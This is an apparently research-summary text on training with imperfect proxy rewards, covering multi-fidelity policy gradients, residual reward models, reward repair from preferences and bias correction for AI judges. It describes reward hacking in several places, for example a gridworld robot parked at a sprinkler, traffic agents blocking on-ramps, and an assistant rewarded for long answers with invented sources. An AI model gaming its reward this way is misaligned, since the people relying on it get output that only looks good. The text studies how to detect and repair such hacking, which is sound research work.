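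Two of the theorem's steps are open to question. The proof multiplies the noise in the gradient by $1-\rho^2$, but Liu and colleagues derive that factor for $X$ before differentiation. They also assume the correlation stays above some positive level for every policy. In an idealised run on the assistant's true reward, the correlation between the judge and the experts falls from 0.89 to 0.45 after five steps and 0.09 after ten. By then D has almost disappeared, and most of the remaining variation in the judge's scores comes from its preference for B over A, which the experts don't share. The control variate then reduces the variance by less than 1%. There is also much less noise to remove, because nearly every answer has the same true reward.

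### Comparison with off-dynamics methods

Liu and colleagues tested MFPG on three simulated robots. The ordinary simulation was the low-fidelity environment, and the high-fidelity one had gravity or friction between half and five times the normal level. Each update used 100 high-fidelity steps and up to 100 times as many low-fidelity steps.

For comparison they adapted two *off-dynamics* methods, which train directly on simulated data but change the rewards to account for the simulator's errors. DARC, by Eysenbach and colleagues, trains classifiers to distinguish accurate steps from simulated ones and uses them to estimate

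$$\tilde r = r_{\text{low}} + \log \frac{P_{\text{high}}(s' \mid s, a)}{P_{\text{low}}(s' \mid s, a)}$$

A simulated step loses reward if its outcome $s'$ would be less likely in the accurate environment than in the simulator. PAR, by Lyu and colleagues, uses accurate data to learn to predict a compressed form of the next state. It then subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared difference between this prediction and the simulated outcome. PAR also trains its policy on the accurate data, whereas DARC uses only corrected simulated data.

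On two of the robots, the simulated data were neutral or helpful. MFPG did significantly better than training on accurate data alone in all eight settings where gravity or friction was between half and twice the normal level. No other method was as consistent, though DARC and PAR sometimes gained much more. On the third robot, HalfCheetah, simulated data tended to hurt performance. Over the same range, DARC did significantly worse than training on accurate data alone, while MFPG did about as well. PAR did best, but it needed separate tuning for each robot.

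The next table shows the number of collapses, meaning cases where a method's median final return was less than half that of training on accurate data alone. The main settings had 20 runs per method, and the additional settings had five.

| Method | Collapses in 15 main settings | Collapses in 24 further settings |
|---|---|---|
| MFPG | 1 | 1 |
| PAR | 1 | 3 |
| DARC | 5 | 7 |
| Simulated data alone | 5 | 8 |

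MFPG helped more when the correlation was higher, as the theory predicts. For one robot, the correlation was high when gravity was 0.8 times normal, moderate at twice normal and close to zero at five times normal, where MFPG learned no faster than the method without a simulator. The benefit also shrank as accurate data became more plentiful. It was clear with 100 or 200 accurate steps per update but mostly disappeared above 500.

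In another experiment, the simulator's reward was the true reward with its sign reversed. A robot trained only on this proxy learned to end each episode as quickly as possible. MFPG did much better than training on accurate data alone, because $c$ can be positive or negative and the variance depends only on $\rho^2$. This case is relatively easy, since a reversed reward contains the same information as the original. The AI judge is harder to use because it is right about D and wrong about C, so no single coefficient suits both.

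### MFPG-PPO

The policy gradient algorithm PPO differs from REINFORCE in ways that matter for a control variate. It collects short stretches of experience from many environments in parallel, uses a critic to evaluate actions, and updates the policy several times on the same batch. In a 2025 preprint, Liu's group simply replaced REINFORCE with PPO inside MFPG, and the result sometimes performed worse than PPO without a simulator.

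A poor estimate of the coefficient can make a control variate harmful. If the learner uses $s$ times the best coefficient, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Z)}{\text{Var}(X_{\text{high}})} = 1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 (1-s)^2$$

At $s = 2$ the proxy no longer reduces the variance. With the assistant's correlation of 0.89, a coefficient that is three times the best value, or the right size with the wrong sign, makes the variance 3.4 times what it would be without the proxy. PPO makes such errors more likely because the learner must estimate $c$ from few pairs, and the best value changes with each update on the same batch. The pairs can also become less correlated because episodes that start together diverge. For example, a robot may fall while its simulated counterpart keeps walking.

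Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems with a new version, MFPG-PPO. Every 20 to 24 steps, it resets the paired simulation to the state that the accurate environment has reached. It trains separate critics for the accurate, paired and unpaired data, and estimates the coefficient again before each update. It uses the simulator only if two checks succeed:

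- The correlation must be distinguishable from zero at 90% confidence.
- The corrected values must vary less than the accurate values alone.

Otherwise it sets $c$ to zero, which leaves ordinary PPO on accurate data. Without these checks, the control variate increased the variance in most iterations, sometimes by a factor of more than a thousand. Removing both the checks and the repeated estimation of $c$ made learning collapse in one test.

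The repeated resets may bias the estimate. The paired simulations start from states that the accurate environment visits, while the unpaired ones, which supply $\mu_{\text{low}}$, run freely in the simulator. If their means differ, the correction shifts the estimate by $c$ times the difference. Liu's group had tried a similar reset in the first version of MFPG but left it out because it sped up learning in one setting and harmed it in another.

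Resetting the unpaired simulations to the same recorded states would remove this bias, but Liu and colleagues prove that it would also limit the noise reduction. The correction could then reduce only the variation among episodes that start from the same state. It couldn't correct for an unlucky set of starting states, even with a perfect simulator. They accepted the bias, so the first version's convergence theorem doesn't cover MFPG-PPO. PPO's use of a critic already falls outside the theorem's assumptions.

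### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The simulation experiments used a humanoid and a four-legged robot on flat and rough ground, with 64 to 512 accurate environments running in parallel instead of the usual 4,096. Across 16 settings (four tasks at four data levels), MFPG-PPO did better than PPO on accurate data alone in 14 and was never distinguishably worse. In the other two, PPO was among the best methods. On the hardest task, the humanoid on rough ground, MFPG-PPO with 8 to 32 accurate environments at least matched PPO with 16 times as much accurate data.

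PAR also improved on PPO in 14 settings and was never distinguishably worse, although its results improved less steadily as accurate data increased. DARC and *co-training*, which pools accurate and simulated data, made some of the largest gains on the four-legged robot, where a policy trained only in simulation already worked well. On the humanoid, where such policies transferred badly, they did worse than PPO or showed no clear gain.

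Liu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube. The arm's camera lost sight of the cube in about 69% of steps, while the simulator always knew where it was. MFPG-PPO and PPO on real data alone started from the same simulation-trained policy, which succeeded 40.0% of the time on the real arm, and then trained for 80 updates with four real episodes per update. MFPG-PPO reached 91.7% (90% to 95% across three runs), and PPO reached 55.0% (30% to 70% across three runs). This is a large difference for 320 real episodes per run, but the experiment didn't include PAR, DARC or co-training, so it doesn't show whether a control variate was the best way to use the simulator.

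The arm experiment also showed that correlation depends on what the learner compares. The real arm usually grasped the cube later than the simulated one, so their values at the same step had a correlation of only about 0.17, which corresponds to a 3% reduction in variance. Sums over whole episodes had a correlation of about 0.6, which corresponds to a 36% reduction. MFPG-PPO therefore used episode sums on the arm, although this left only four pairs per update for estimating the coefficient.

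### Dividing a budget between labels and proxy scores

If proxy scores also cost money, the learner has to decide how many to buy. Let $m$ be the number of true labels and $\nu$ the number of proxy scores per true label, including those for the labelled answers. With the best coefficient, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X_{\text{high}})}{m}\left(1-\rho^2 + \frac{\rho^2}{\nu}\right)$$

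A true label costs $w_{\text{high}}$ and a proxy score $w_{\text{low}}$, so buying more scores per label leaves money for fewer labels. For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

$$(w_{\text{high}} + w_{\text{low}}\,\nu)\left(1-\rho^2 + \frac{\rho^2}{\nu}\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\nu^* = \sqrt{\frac{w_{\text{high}}}{w_{\text{low}}}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

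or 1 if the formula gives less. Liu and colleagues took this rule from earlier work on engineering simulations and recalculate it before each round of data collection.

If a true label costs a dollar and a judge's score costs a cent, the assistant's correlation of 0.89 gives an optimal ratio of $\nu^* = \sqrt{100 \times 0.80 / 0.20} = 20$ scores per label. At that ratio, $100 buys about 83 true labels and 1,660 proxy scores, which together give an estimate as precise as 345 true labels would alone. The earlier batch of 1,000 answers with ten labels cost $20 and had 100 scores per label, so too much of the money went to the judge. Spending the same $20 on about 17 labels and 330 scores would reduce the standard error from 0.041 to 0.034, ignoring the cost of producing the answers.

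Liu and colleagues note that the proxy may not be worth buying even when $\nu^*$ is above 1. With a cost ratio of 10, the formula allocates budget to additional proxy scores once the correlation passes 0.30, but spending the whole budget on true labels gives a more precise estimate until the correlation reaches about 0.57. With a ratio of 100, these thresholds fall to 0.10 and 0.20.

A version of MFPG-PPO that used this rule, with an assumed cost ratio of 10, beat PPO in all 16 simulated settings. However, the comparison favours this version because its budget covered the accurate data and the 4,096 cheap environments of the standard version. Up to ten elevenths of that budget could go to accurate data, since each accurate environment needed a paired cheap one. Where PPO had 64 accurate environments, this version would have between about 290 and 430 for any correlation up to 0.9.

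### Labels from the current policy

Control variates need fresh true labels throughout training, because both MFPG and MFPG-PPO estimate the gradient of the current policy. Once the policy changes, the old labels are for answers drawn from a different distribution. A learner could reweight them by how likely the new policy is to produce each answer, but reweighting adds noise.

The total amount of accurate data can be large even when each update uses little. The first MFPG experiments ran for up to a million accurate steps. In the MFPG-PPO simulations, even 64 accurate environments produced more than six million steps over a full run. Only the experiment on the real arm used few enough episodes for people to plausibly have judged them by hand.

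A control variate doesn't help the policy discover new behaviour either. Its correction averages to zero, so it reduces noise in the update without changing the expected direction. If a robot never succeeds and every true reward in the sample is zero, the covariance and the best coefficient are also zero. A proxy that rewards partial progress could guide the robot at this stage, but not if it is used only as a control variate. In the MFPG-PPO simulations, Liu and colleagues initially trained all policies that used accurate data in the less accurate simulator, because exploring from scratch with so little accurate data is difficult.

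A trainer with a good proxy therefore gives up some speed by using it only to reduce noise. In the idealised run on the judge's scores alone, the assistant made most of the possible gain within ten steps, using no true labels. A control variate would have needed true labels at each of those steps, but it would also have kept the expected update pointed away from C.

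## Learning a correction to the proxy reward

A control variate uses the proxy's scores without following them. A learner can instead keep training on the proxy and use true labels to repair it where it is wrong. The true reward always equals the proxy plus a correction:

$$r = p + g$$

The correction $g = -b$ cancels the proxy's bias $b$. The learner keeps $p$ fixed, trains a network to estimate $g$ from true labels, and maximises the sum of $p$ and this estimate.

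The equation holds for any two rewards, so it doesn't by itself make learning easier, but it helps when $g$ is simpler than $r$. In the assistant example, a network that learned $r$ from scratch would have to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The AI judge already scores D (short, wrong answers) low, and its only dangerous error is scoring C (long answers with invented sources) too high. The correction therefore needs to detect invented sources, but its size doesn't need to be precise, because subtracting anything more than 0.05 from C's score leaves B (long, correct answers) with the highest score.

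If the proxy measures something else entirely, $g$ can be harder to learn than $r$. Suppose the proxy reward for an insulin-dosing program is the cost of treatment, and the true reward is the patient's health risk. The correction then has to cancel the cost and add the health risk.

### The proxy as a first guess

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, apply this idea to robots that learn from preferences. They derive their method, RRM, from Bayes' rule. Before seeing any labels, the learner believes that the true reward of each behaviour follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the proxy, with variance $v$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of the observed preferences under any candidate reward. The most probable reward is then the one that minimises

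$$-\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{2v}\sum_y g(y)^2, \qquad r = p + g$$

The first sum is the usual reward-model loss over pairs in which a judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The second comes from the Gaussian and penalises large corrections, so without labels the best estimate is the proxy itself.

The variance $v$ determines how much evidence it takes to reverse the proxy's ranking. The judge scores C 0.05 higher than B. With $v = 1$, B leads by 0.64 after winning a single comparison. With $v = 0.01$, C still leads by 0.01 after B wins seven of ten comparisons, and B leads by only 0.03 after winning 14 of 20.

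The RRM program leaves out this penalty. Instead, the correction network ends in a tanh function, which keeps its output between −1 and 1 at every step. This is a looser restriction than the derivation suggests, because tanh only limits the size of each correction, whereas the Gaussian pulls it towards zero. Where there are no labels, $g$ can take any value between −1 and 1, depending on how the network generalises.

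Three networks, each with three layers of 256 units, compute the correction from the robot's situation, its action and the proxy reward for that action. The rest of RRM follows PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns a reward model from preferences alone. A judge compares clips of 50 steps, the networks learn from its choices, and the program recalculates the rewards of all stored experience before the policy trains on it.

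### What the bound implies for large errors

Because each correction lies between −1 and 1, $g$ can change the difference between two rewards by at most 2. That is more than enough for the assistant, where C has to lose 0.75 relative to B to match the true reward. But *Correlated Proxies* points out that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

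Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RRM could not correct a proxy with a much larger spread than the bound, so they divide the proxy by its standard deviation when that exceeds 1. This doesn't always help. Suppose a proxy wrongly gives a reward of 100 in one situation and 0 elsewhere, and the policy has spent a share $q$ of its time in that situation. The standard deviation is $100\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the false reward after division is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. That is about 10 when $q$ is 1% and never less than 2, so the correction could shrink the false reward but not remove it.

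### Results on robot tasks

Cao and colleagues tested RRM on two walking tasks and on four tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button or opening a door. They repeated two of the arm tasks with camera images instead of exact object positions. A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences. The proxy was a hand-written formula, a formula written by the language model GPT-5, or a reward learned from demonstrations. All three versions of RRM learned faster than PEBBLE.

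In one test on two arm tasks, policies trained on the proxy alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while RRM, which adds the learned correction, reached 100%, even with a proxy that rewarded only moving the hand towards the object. Keeping the proxy fixed also mattered. When Cao and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on preferences, instead of adding a correction to it, success levelled off at 20%. The reward network had almost stopped learning when the training objective changed.

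A plausible proxy can still reward the wrong behavior. For one walking task, GPT-5 wrote a reward that adds up points for speed, posture and height, whereas the true reward multiplies speed and posture terms. A robot that stands still earns half of the proxy's maximum reward. The correction first has to cancel that incentive, and on the walking tasks learning was slower with this proxy than with a simple reward for keeping the torso upright.

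RRM also did better when some labels were wrong. The next table shows success rates on the button-pressing task. In the first row, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so mistakes are most common in close comparisons. In the other rows, the program reverses a fixed share of the labels at random.

| Labels | Preferences alone | RRM, hand-written proxy | RRM, GPT-5 proxy | RRM, proxy from demonstrations |
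|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 86.6% |
| 10% reversed | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% reversed | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

The method without a proxy was PEBBLE in the first row and a later method, MRN, in the others. Reversed labels are especially harmful because they affect obvious comparisons as well as close ones. They can't change the proxy, however, and the bound on $g$ may also limit the damage. This protection covers only a narrow range of error rates, since raising the rate from 10% to 15% halved the success of the best version. These results come from a single task.

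In another experiment, the proxy was the hand-written formula with its sign reversed. The robot learned nothing when trained on this proxy alone, but RRM still reached 100% success at pressing the button. The correction network takes the proxy reward as an input, so it can learn that lower scores are better. BiPaRS and MFPG also benefited from a reversed reward. But on a door-unlocking task, RRM with the reversed proxy learned more slowly than PEBBLE did without any proxy.

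Only one experiment used human preferences. Five volunteers answered 400 queries about a robot arm opening a window, and RRM learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. The interface showed each clip's true reward as a reference for close cases, which could have influenced the answers. But when the clip with the higher reward looked clumsy, most volunteers preferred the other one.

Cao and colleagues also tested RRM on a real robot arm, using policies trained entirely in simulation with labels computed from the true reward. On the hardest of three tasks, RRM succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 training steps, while PEBBLE never succeeded. On the two easier tasks, the difference was only five percentage points by the end of training.

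### Repairing a proxy that the policy exploits

A preference that contradicts the proxy doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. If experts prefer A to C while the judge prefers C, the learner can raise A's score or lower C's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes a method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), that favours lowering the overrated behaviour. If $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over an episode $\tau$, its loss is

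$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(p+g) \;+\; \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{proxy right}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{proxy wrong}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2\big]$$

where $\tau_w$ is the episode that the judge preferred and $\tau_l$ the other one.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, which makes the repaired reward fit the labels.
- The $\lambda_1$ term covers pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. It discourages any correction to them.
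- The $\lambda_2$ term covers pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It discourages changes to the preferred episode, so the network has to lower the score of the other one.

Both weights shrink as labels accumulate, so that the labels can eventually overrule these assumptions.

The loss suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour, which is the usual cause of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues note that the opposite error, where complex behaviour has a low proxy reward but a high true reward, is much less worrying because training on the proxy is unlikely to discover that behaviour.

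PBRR also changes which episodes the judge compares. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Sample episodes from this policy and from a fixed reference policy, and have the judge compare each episode of one with each episode of the other.
3. Fit $g$ again to all the preferences collected so far.

For the assistant, this solves the problem that experts rarely see C. Of 100 random pairs from the starting policy, only about two include C. But a policy fully trained on the judge's scores always answers C, so every pair compares C with an answer from the reference policy. If the reference is the starting policy, C's predicted win rate is 57% based on the judge's scores but only 37% by the experts' standard, and 100 comparisons are enough to make that difference clear. However, the policy must first learn to exploit the proxy, which is acceptable in a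 simulation but could be dangerous elsewhere.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first guarantee for PBRR limits its regret, which here is the average shortfall in true return of the two policies compared in each round, summed over the rounds. It assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of an episode and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also requires an additional exploration rule. PBRR may compare the current policy with the reference policy only if both could still be the best policy, given the labels so far, and if the comparison is nearly as informative as the most informative one available. Otherwise it has to use the most informative pair. A constant $C_1 \ge 1$ defines "nearly". When the effects of actions are known, regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

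$$C_1\, d\, \sqrt{T}$$

leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the problem. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero.

This bound matches the one for an earlier method that learns from preferences without a proxy, except for the extra factor $C_1$, so it doesn't show that a proxy helps. The bound also doesn't apply to the main experiments, which leave out the exploration rule because finding the most informative pair is intractable in complex tasks. A separate check used the rule on three random problems with six states each, and regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. However, the check used a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem requires, because the theoretical margin would never have ruled out any policy.

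Another theorem covers the version without the exploration rule. If the best policy for the repaired reward is the same in two consecutive rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. By either definition of reward hacking, it is then not hacking relative to that reference. The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The labels contain no mistakes.
- They rank episodes by how much expected return the policy's choices gave up compared with the best possible choices, which removes the effect of luck.
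- The judge compares every episode that the current policy can produce with every episode that the reference policy can produce.
- The repaired reward agrees with all the labels, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ go to zero.

The current policy is the best one for the repaired reward, so each of its episodes scores at least as high under that reward as any reference episode. The repaired reward matches the judge's labels from the previous round, which compared the same two policies. The judge must therefore have ranked every episode of the current policy at least as high as every reference episode, which proves that the current policy's average is at least as high as the reference policy's.

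The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop changing, or that the final policy will be much better than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives an example with four options in which PBRR gets stuck. After one repair, the policy chooses a better option than the reference policy does. The proxy ranks this pair correctly, so the loss discourages further changes, and the learner never tries an even better option that the proxy underrates.

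### Four tasks with exploitable proxies

Three of PBRR's test environments come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which built simulations to study when reward hacking occurs. It tested nine faulty proxies and found that true reward fell in five cases as the policy networks became larger. In four of these, it fell abruptly at a certain size. In the pandemic simulation, for example, larger networks learned to impose restrictions before clear signs of infection appeared. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but caused political damage that the proxy left out.

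The fourth environment is a small grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which a robot has to water tomatoes.

| Environment | Proxy reward | What a policy trained on it does | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Health and the economy, without the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates measures that governments took |
| Glucose | Cost of treatment instead of health risk | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple insulin controller |
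| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few examples of human-like driving |
| Tomatoes | Watered tomatoes, plus a reward at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

The glucose task uses cost as the proxy reward and health risk as the true reward. Pan and colleagues originally did the reverse, taking the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment.

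The correction $g$ is simple in two of these tasks. In the pandemic simulation it is the missing political cost, and in the grid it only has to cancel the reward at the sprinkler. In the glucose and traffic tasks, the proxy measures a different quantity, so $g$ may be as complex as the true reward.

After two repairs, PBRR clearly led every other method in three of the four environments. In the fourth, the traffic task, it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. No other method had a better final result, including those that keep the policy close to the reference policy. The original experiments used three runs per method. In a repetition with nine runs, which was shorter in three of the environments, PBRR had a statistically significant lead over every alternative in at least one round, again except in traffic.

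Learning a reward from scratch was often unstable. In the tomato grid, one reward model trained this way on 1,800 preferences learned that episodes with more visits to tomatoes were better. It therefore rewarded standing on a tomato, and the policy stayed on a single tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit.

PBRR needs some information from its proxy, and it didn't come close to the best result in the tomato grid when the proxy was a randomly initialised network. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, as long as it behaves differently enough from the current policy to show what the proxy overrates. PBRR's results hardly changed when the reference policy was randomly initialised. PBRR also repaired proxies that underrated good behaviour, though this took more preferences in the grid.

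A repaired reward can still contain exploitable errors. New policies trained on the repaired rewards performed well in the pandemic, glucose and traffic tasks. But in the glucose task, performance eventually fell when training continued far beyond the number of steps used during the repair.

### Why RRM did worse on these tasks

RRM succeeded with robot arms but performed poorly in the PBRR experiments. A likely reason is that the proxies differ. A reward for moving the hand towards an object brings the robot to where it can learn the rest of the task, while a reward for standing at the sprinkler keeps the robot away from most of the tomatoes.

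The tomato grid shows how the learning fails. The first policy heads for the sprinkler, and RRM collects comparisons between episodes of that policy. All of these episodes exploit the sprinkler, so no label shows that the sprinkler is worthless. The judge prefers episodes that pass more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raises the reward along that path. The next policy follows the same path, and the robot never reaches the tomatoes in the other half of the grid. The assistant could get stuck in the same way once it always answers C, because comparing one C with another can't show that B is better.

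Differences in implementation may also have contributed. Cao and colleagues draw their clips from a memory of everything the robot has done, including its clumsy early attempts, which may provide a contrast similar to that of PBRR's random reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes its version of RRM as choosing pairs from the policy trained on the current reward. That version also compares complete episodes instead of short clips, which makes it harder to tell which steps were good, and uses a different learning algorithm. It keeps the bound of 1 on the correction, which could be too tight if the proxy has a larger scale.

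PBRR differs from RRM in both its loss and its choice of pairs, and two ablations separate their effects. The first kept PBRR's pairs but used the standard preference loss. Results were less stable and the average true reward was lower in all four environments. In the tomato grid, the judge usually preferred the reference policy's episodes at first, so the standard loss raised the reward wherever the reference policy went. The learner then copied the reference policy and ignored the same tomatoes. The second ablation combined PBRR's loss with RRM's way of choosing pairs. It needed more preferences than PBRR in every environment except traffic.

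Both parts therefore contribute to the advantage in most of these tasks. In two of the environments, either of the loss's two penalty terms was enough, but removing the $\lambda_1$ term hurt most in the pandemic task and removing the $\lambda_2$ term hurt most in the glucose task.

Another test replaced half of PBRR's comparisons with pairs in which both episodes came from the current policy. This slowed early learning in the tomato and pandemic tasks and led to a later decline in the glucose task. In the pandemic task, however, the mixture eventually overtook ordinary PBRR. Comparisons with a reference policy expose large errors well, but comparisons within the current policy may become useful once those errors are gone.

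### Simulated judges

Apart from the volunteers' 400 answers, all the preferences in the RRM and PBRR experiments came from programs with access to the true reward, which probably makes the labels too reliable. PBRR's simulated judge follows the Bradley-Terry model on the return of whole episodes, so when two returns differ by 10, it picks the better episode 99.995% of the time. In the traffic simulation, blocking the ramps can lower the return by thousands of points, and the judge would almost never mislabel a difference that large.

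PBRR performed worse in the tomato grid when the labels were much noisier. Halving the effect of differences in return on the labels caused this drop; a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was then labelled correctly 75% of the time. Weakening the effect by 10% made no difference.

The number of labels is another obstacle. PBRR compares every sampled episode of one policy with every sampled episode of the other, so each round needs 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At Lambert's lowest price of a dollar per label, one round of the pandemic task would cost over $6,000, and comparing two entire pandemics is harder than choosing between two answers. Those comparisons involve only 158 episodes, so it might be cheaper to have experts score each episode once, if they could do so consistently.

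### Correcting actions instead of rewards

A person who sees a mistake may find it easier to say what the learner should have done than to compare two complete episodes. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combine such advice with a proxy that stays uncorrected. Their method, ICoPro, learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ and chooses the action with the highest value. A person watches short segments of its behaviour and may name a better action $a^L$ for one of the states. The learner then minimises the *margin loss*

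$$\max_a\big[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a^L, a)\,\big] - Q(s, a^L)$$

where $\ell$ is zero for the recommended action and a fixed positive margin for every other action. The loss reaches zero once the recommended action's value exceeds all the others by at least the margin.

ICoPro first trains on the recommendations alone. It then trains on the proxy reward and the margin loss together, so that the proxy guides it in states without recommendations and the effect of the recommendations spreads to earlier states. To stabilise learning, it also treats its own recent choices in unlabelled states as if a person had recommended them.

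Advice of this kind directly changes what the policy does, without requiring anyone to work out which part of the reward was wrong. But the person has to know a better action, and the method assumes a limited set of actions. The advice also affects only one learner's value estimates, whereas a repaired reward can be used to train a new policy. The faulty proxy continues to bias those estimates toward the behavior it rewards.

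In the experiments, the learner received advice on at most 1% of its actions. In the video game Boxing, ICoPro scored 61.5, compared with 2.0 for training on the proxy alone and 25.0 for training on the advice alone. The simulated adviser scored 66.1. ICoPro's performance held up when fewer than a quarter of the recommendations were random, and when half were random it could do much better than the adviser.

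However, the game results provide little evidence about reward hacking. The proxy kept only the sign of each change in the score, and the advisers were policies trained on that proxy. They had learned to play well from it, so the proxy, though slow to learn from, was not badly misleading.

A small study with human advisers used 500 recommendations per task. In Pong, ICoPro scored 7.8 on average, while a policy that only imitated the advice scored −11.3. In a driving simulation where the proxy reward only penalised crashes, ICoPro learned from the advice to overtake at high speed. It still crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for imitation alone. Jiang and colleagues do not establish which errors in the proxy and the advice would reliably cancel out.

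## Correcting AI preference labels with a small human-labelled set

RRM and PBRR treat preference labels as accurate and use them to repair a separate proxy. In language model training, the labels themselves are often the proxy, because an AI judge produced them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) says that trainers increasingly replace human preference labels with AI ones. AI labels are much cheaper. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that human labelling is slow and that disagreements between people make results hard to reproduce when scoring has to run continuously during training.

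Judges that compare answers can detect smaller differences than judges that score one answer at a time, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out. Some recent judges are more elaborate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V4 used a rubric to judge its own answers during training, while the judge for Kimi K3 writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. Neither developer reports whether the judge's scores match how often answers are actually good.

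### How AI judges err

Position bias is the easiest error to measure, because the trainer can swap the two answers and run the judge again. *BayesJudge* (2026) did this with three judges on a collection of summaries and counted the pairs where the verdict changed.

| Judge | Pairs affected by order | Chose the second answer both times | Chose the first answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 |
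| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 |

All three judges leaned towards the second answer, whereas Xia and colleagues describe the bias found in 2023 as a preference for the first. A correction designed for one judge may therefore make another worse.

Asking the AI judge to compare each pair of answers in both orders, then averaging the results, removes much of the bias from answer order. Without averaging, an ordinary judge in Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on one benchmark and 8.8 on another. *DIAL* (2026) estimates order effects separately from the other ways judges differ from human preferences. Swapping the answers requires no human labels, so the trainer can save those for errors that swapping doesn't reveal.

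One error in AI preference labels is length bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes judges that score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing of value. Another error is self-preference, where a judge favours its own answers or those of related models. It is hard to measure because those answers may really be better, a problem *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence for a simpler explanation for self-preference, that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

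Measuring a judge's length bias or self-preference requires an independent measure of quality, usually human labels. A trainer who has those labels can correct the judge's total error without identifying each cause.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 10,000 questions and prefers X on 62% of them. On another 200 questions, drawn at random from the same source, the judge prefers X on 60% and people prefer X on 52%.

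Pooling all the labels gives 61.8%, because 200 human labels barely affect an average over 10,200. *Prediction-powered inference* instead uses the 200 pairs to estimate the judge's bias, which is 60 − 52 = 8 points, and subtracts it. The corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write this as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat z_j - z_j)$$

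where $\hat z$ is the judge's label and $z$ the human one, each equal to 1 for X and 0 for Y. There are $N$ pairs with only an AI label and $n$ pairs with both. The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\hat z - z)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(\hat z)}{N}}$$

The first variance depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, which can't be calculated from the averages of 60% and 52%. If they disagree on 40 of the 200 pairs, the judge must have chosen X against the human label 28 times and Y against it 12 times. The corrected estimate is then 54% with a margin of 6.2 points, so it remains unclear whether people prefer X. The judge's labels alone would give 62% with a margin of one point, which looks decisive but ignores the judge's bias. More AI labels would barely reduce the margin of the corrected estimate, because almost all of the remaining error comes from having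 only 200 human labels.

| Disagreement between judge and people | Margin of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 8%, all in favour of X | ±3.9 points |
| 20% | ±6.2 points |
| 25% | ±6.9 points |
| 40% | ±8.7 points |

The human labels alone have a margin of 6.9 points, so this estimate is less precise than using them alone if the judge disagrees with people more than about 25% of the time. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$ that depends on the data. The estimate becomes $52 + \lambda(62 - 60)$, the control variate from earlier with its best coefficient. With 20% disagreement, $\lambda$ is about 0.6 and the estimate is 53.2% with a margin of 5.5 points, which is as precise as about 310 human labels without a judge.

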